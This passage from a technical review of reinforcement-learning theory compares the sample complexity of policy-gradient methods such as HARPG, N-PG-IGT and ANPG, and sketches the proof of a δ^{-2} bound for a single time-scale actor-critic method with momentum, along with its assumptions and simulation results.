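HARPG, which is SHARP with or without normalised steps, reaches a sample complexity of order δ^{-2} with two trajectories per update, and its guarantee covers the last iterate. Cesani and colleagues list it as requiring additional second-order smoothness. Fatkhullin and colleagues' theorem for HARPG assumes that the second derivatives of the log-policy are bounded, but it does not need a Lipschitz Hessian, which N-PG-IGT does. HARPG avoids that assumption by evaluating the Hessian at a random point between successive policies, which keeps the estimated change in the gradient unbiased.

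Fatkhullin and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated humanoid, using the best of 13 initial step sizes for each. N-PG-IGT performed best, and HARPG did consistently worse than the other methods despite its better exponent. They suspect that the Hessian products are much noisier than the gradients, which rules out longer steps. Their variance bounds are consistent with this, since the Hessian bound contains the square of the episode length. On a simpler reaching task, HARPG was faster than vanilla policy gradient when the initial steps were small.

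Natural-gradient methods move along u = F(θ)^{-1}∇J(θ), the vector that fits the advantage in the domination proof. According to Cesani and colleagues, the accelerated method ANPG (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) also needs on the order of δ^{-2} trajectories. ANPG estimates each direction by solving an auxiliary stochastic optimisation problem, and its guarantee is for an average over iterates.

### What a learned critic adds

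The methods so far estimate gradients from whole trajectories. An actor-critic method updates its policy (the actor) using a learned table or network Q(s, a) (the critic), which predicts the return from taking action a in state s. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* proves a δ^{-2} bound for such a method with finitely many states and actions, whereas earlier analyses of similar methods gave δ^{-3}. The bound counts sampled transitions instead of trajectories, and drawing a state from the right distribution takes 1/(1−γ) environment steps on average.

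At step k, the actor draws a state and action from the current policy and adds η_k times the estimated advantage to that pair's parameter. The critic draws an old transition (s, a, s′) from a buffer and computes the prediction error

R(s, a) + γΣ_{a′} π(a′ | s′)Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

It computes this error with both the current and the previous policy and critic, and combines the two results with the STORM formula. It needs no importance weight because the environment's transition probabilities don't depend on the policy and the formula averages over the next action exactly. Only the frequencies of the state-action pairs change during training. The buffer holds a fixed fraction of all past samples, so these frequencies change slowly but memory use grows without limit.

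The actor needs no variance reduction because its noise shrinks with the gradient. With an exact critic, the mean square of its sampled update is the average squared advantage. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, this is at most 2√(|S||A|)·‖∇J(θ)‖, where |A| is the number of actions. The noise term in the descent inequality is therefore of order η²‖∇J‖ instead of the usual η². Up to constants, this term is at most a small part of the progress η‖∇J‖² plus a term of order η³. The δ^{-3} lower bound does not apply here because, in its hard cases, the noise stays at a fixed level near the optimum.

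The critic's errors add two recursions to the proof. Let r be the expected lost return, z² the critic's mean squared error and w² that of its momentum estimate. Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, one step changes them by at most

- r: −η‖∇J‖² + ηz² + η³,
- z²: −ηz² + ηw² + η‖∇J‖² + η³,
- w²: −η²w² + η²z² + η⁴.

A wrong critic biases the actor, and each policy update changes the values that the critic has to predict. The momentum error w shrinks at a rate of η², more slowly than the lost return r and the critic error z, which shrink at a rate of η. The sum r + z² + w² therefore need not decrease, so the proof uses X = ηr + ηz² + w² and shows that X falls by at least a multiple of X², apart from a term of order η⁴. With η_k of order k^{-1/2}, X is of order 1/k. Dividing by η_k bounds the lost return by order k^{-1/2}, which is the δ^{-2} rate.

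The theorem's constants depend implicitly on κ, and therefore on the smallest probability of an optimal action. The proof also assumes that the critic's error contracts at a fixed rate λ > 0. If the critic is wrong about only one state-action pair, that rate cannot exceed the pair's share of the samples. As a softmax policy approaches a deterministic optimum, the share of inferior actions approaches zero, so a fixed λ requires continued exploration. Sampling the critic's transitions from a fixed distribution that covers every pair would provide it. The paper mentions this as an alternative to the buffer.

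In the paper's simulations of small random decision processes, one with ten states and five actions, the method consistently outperformed the version without momentum.
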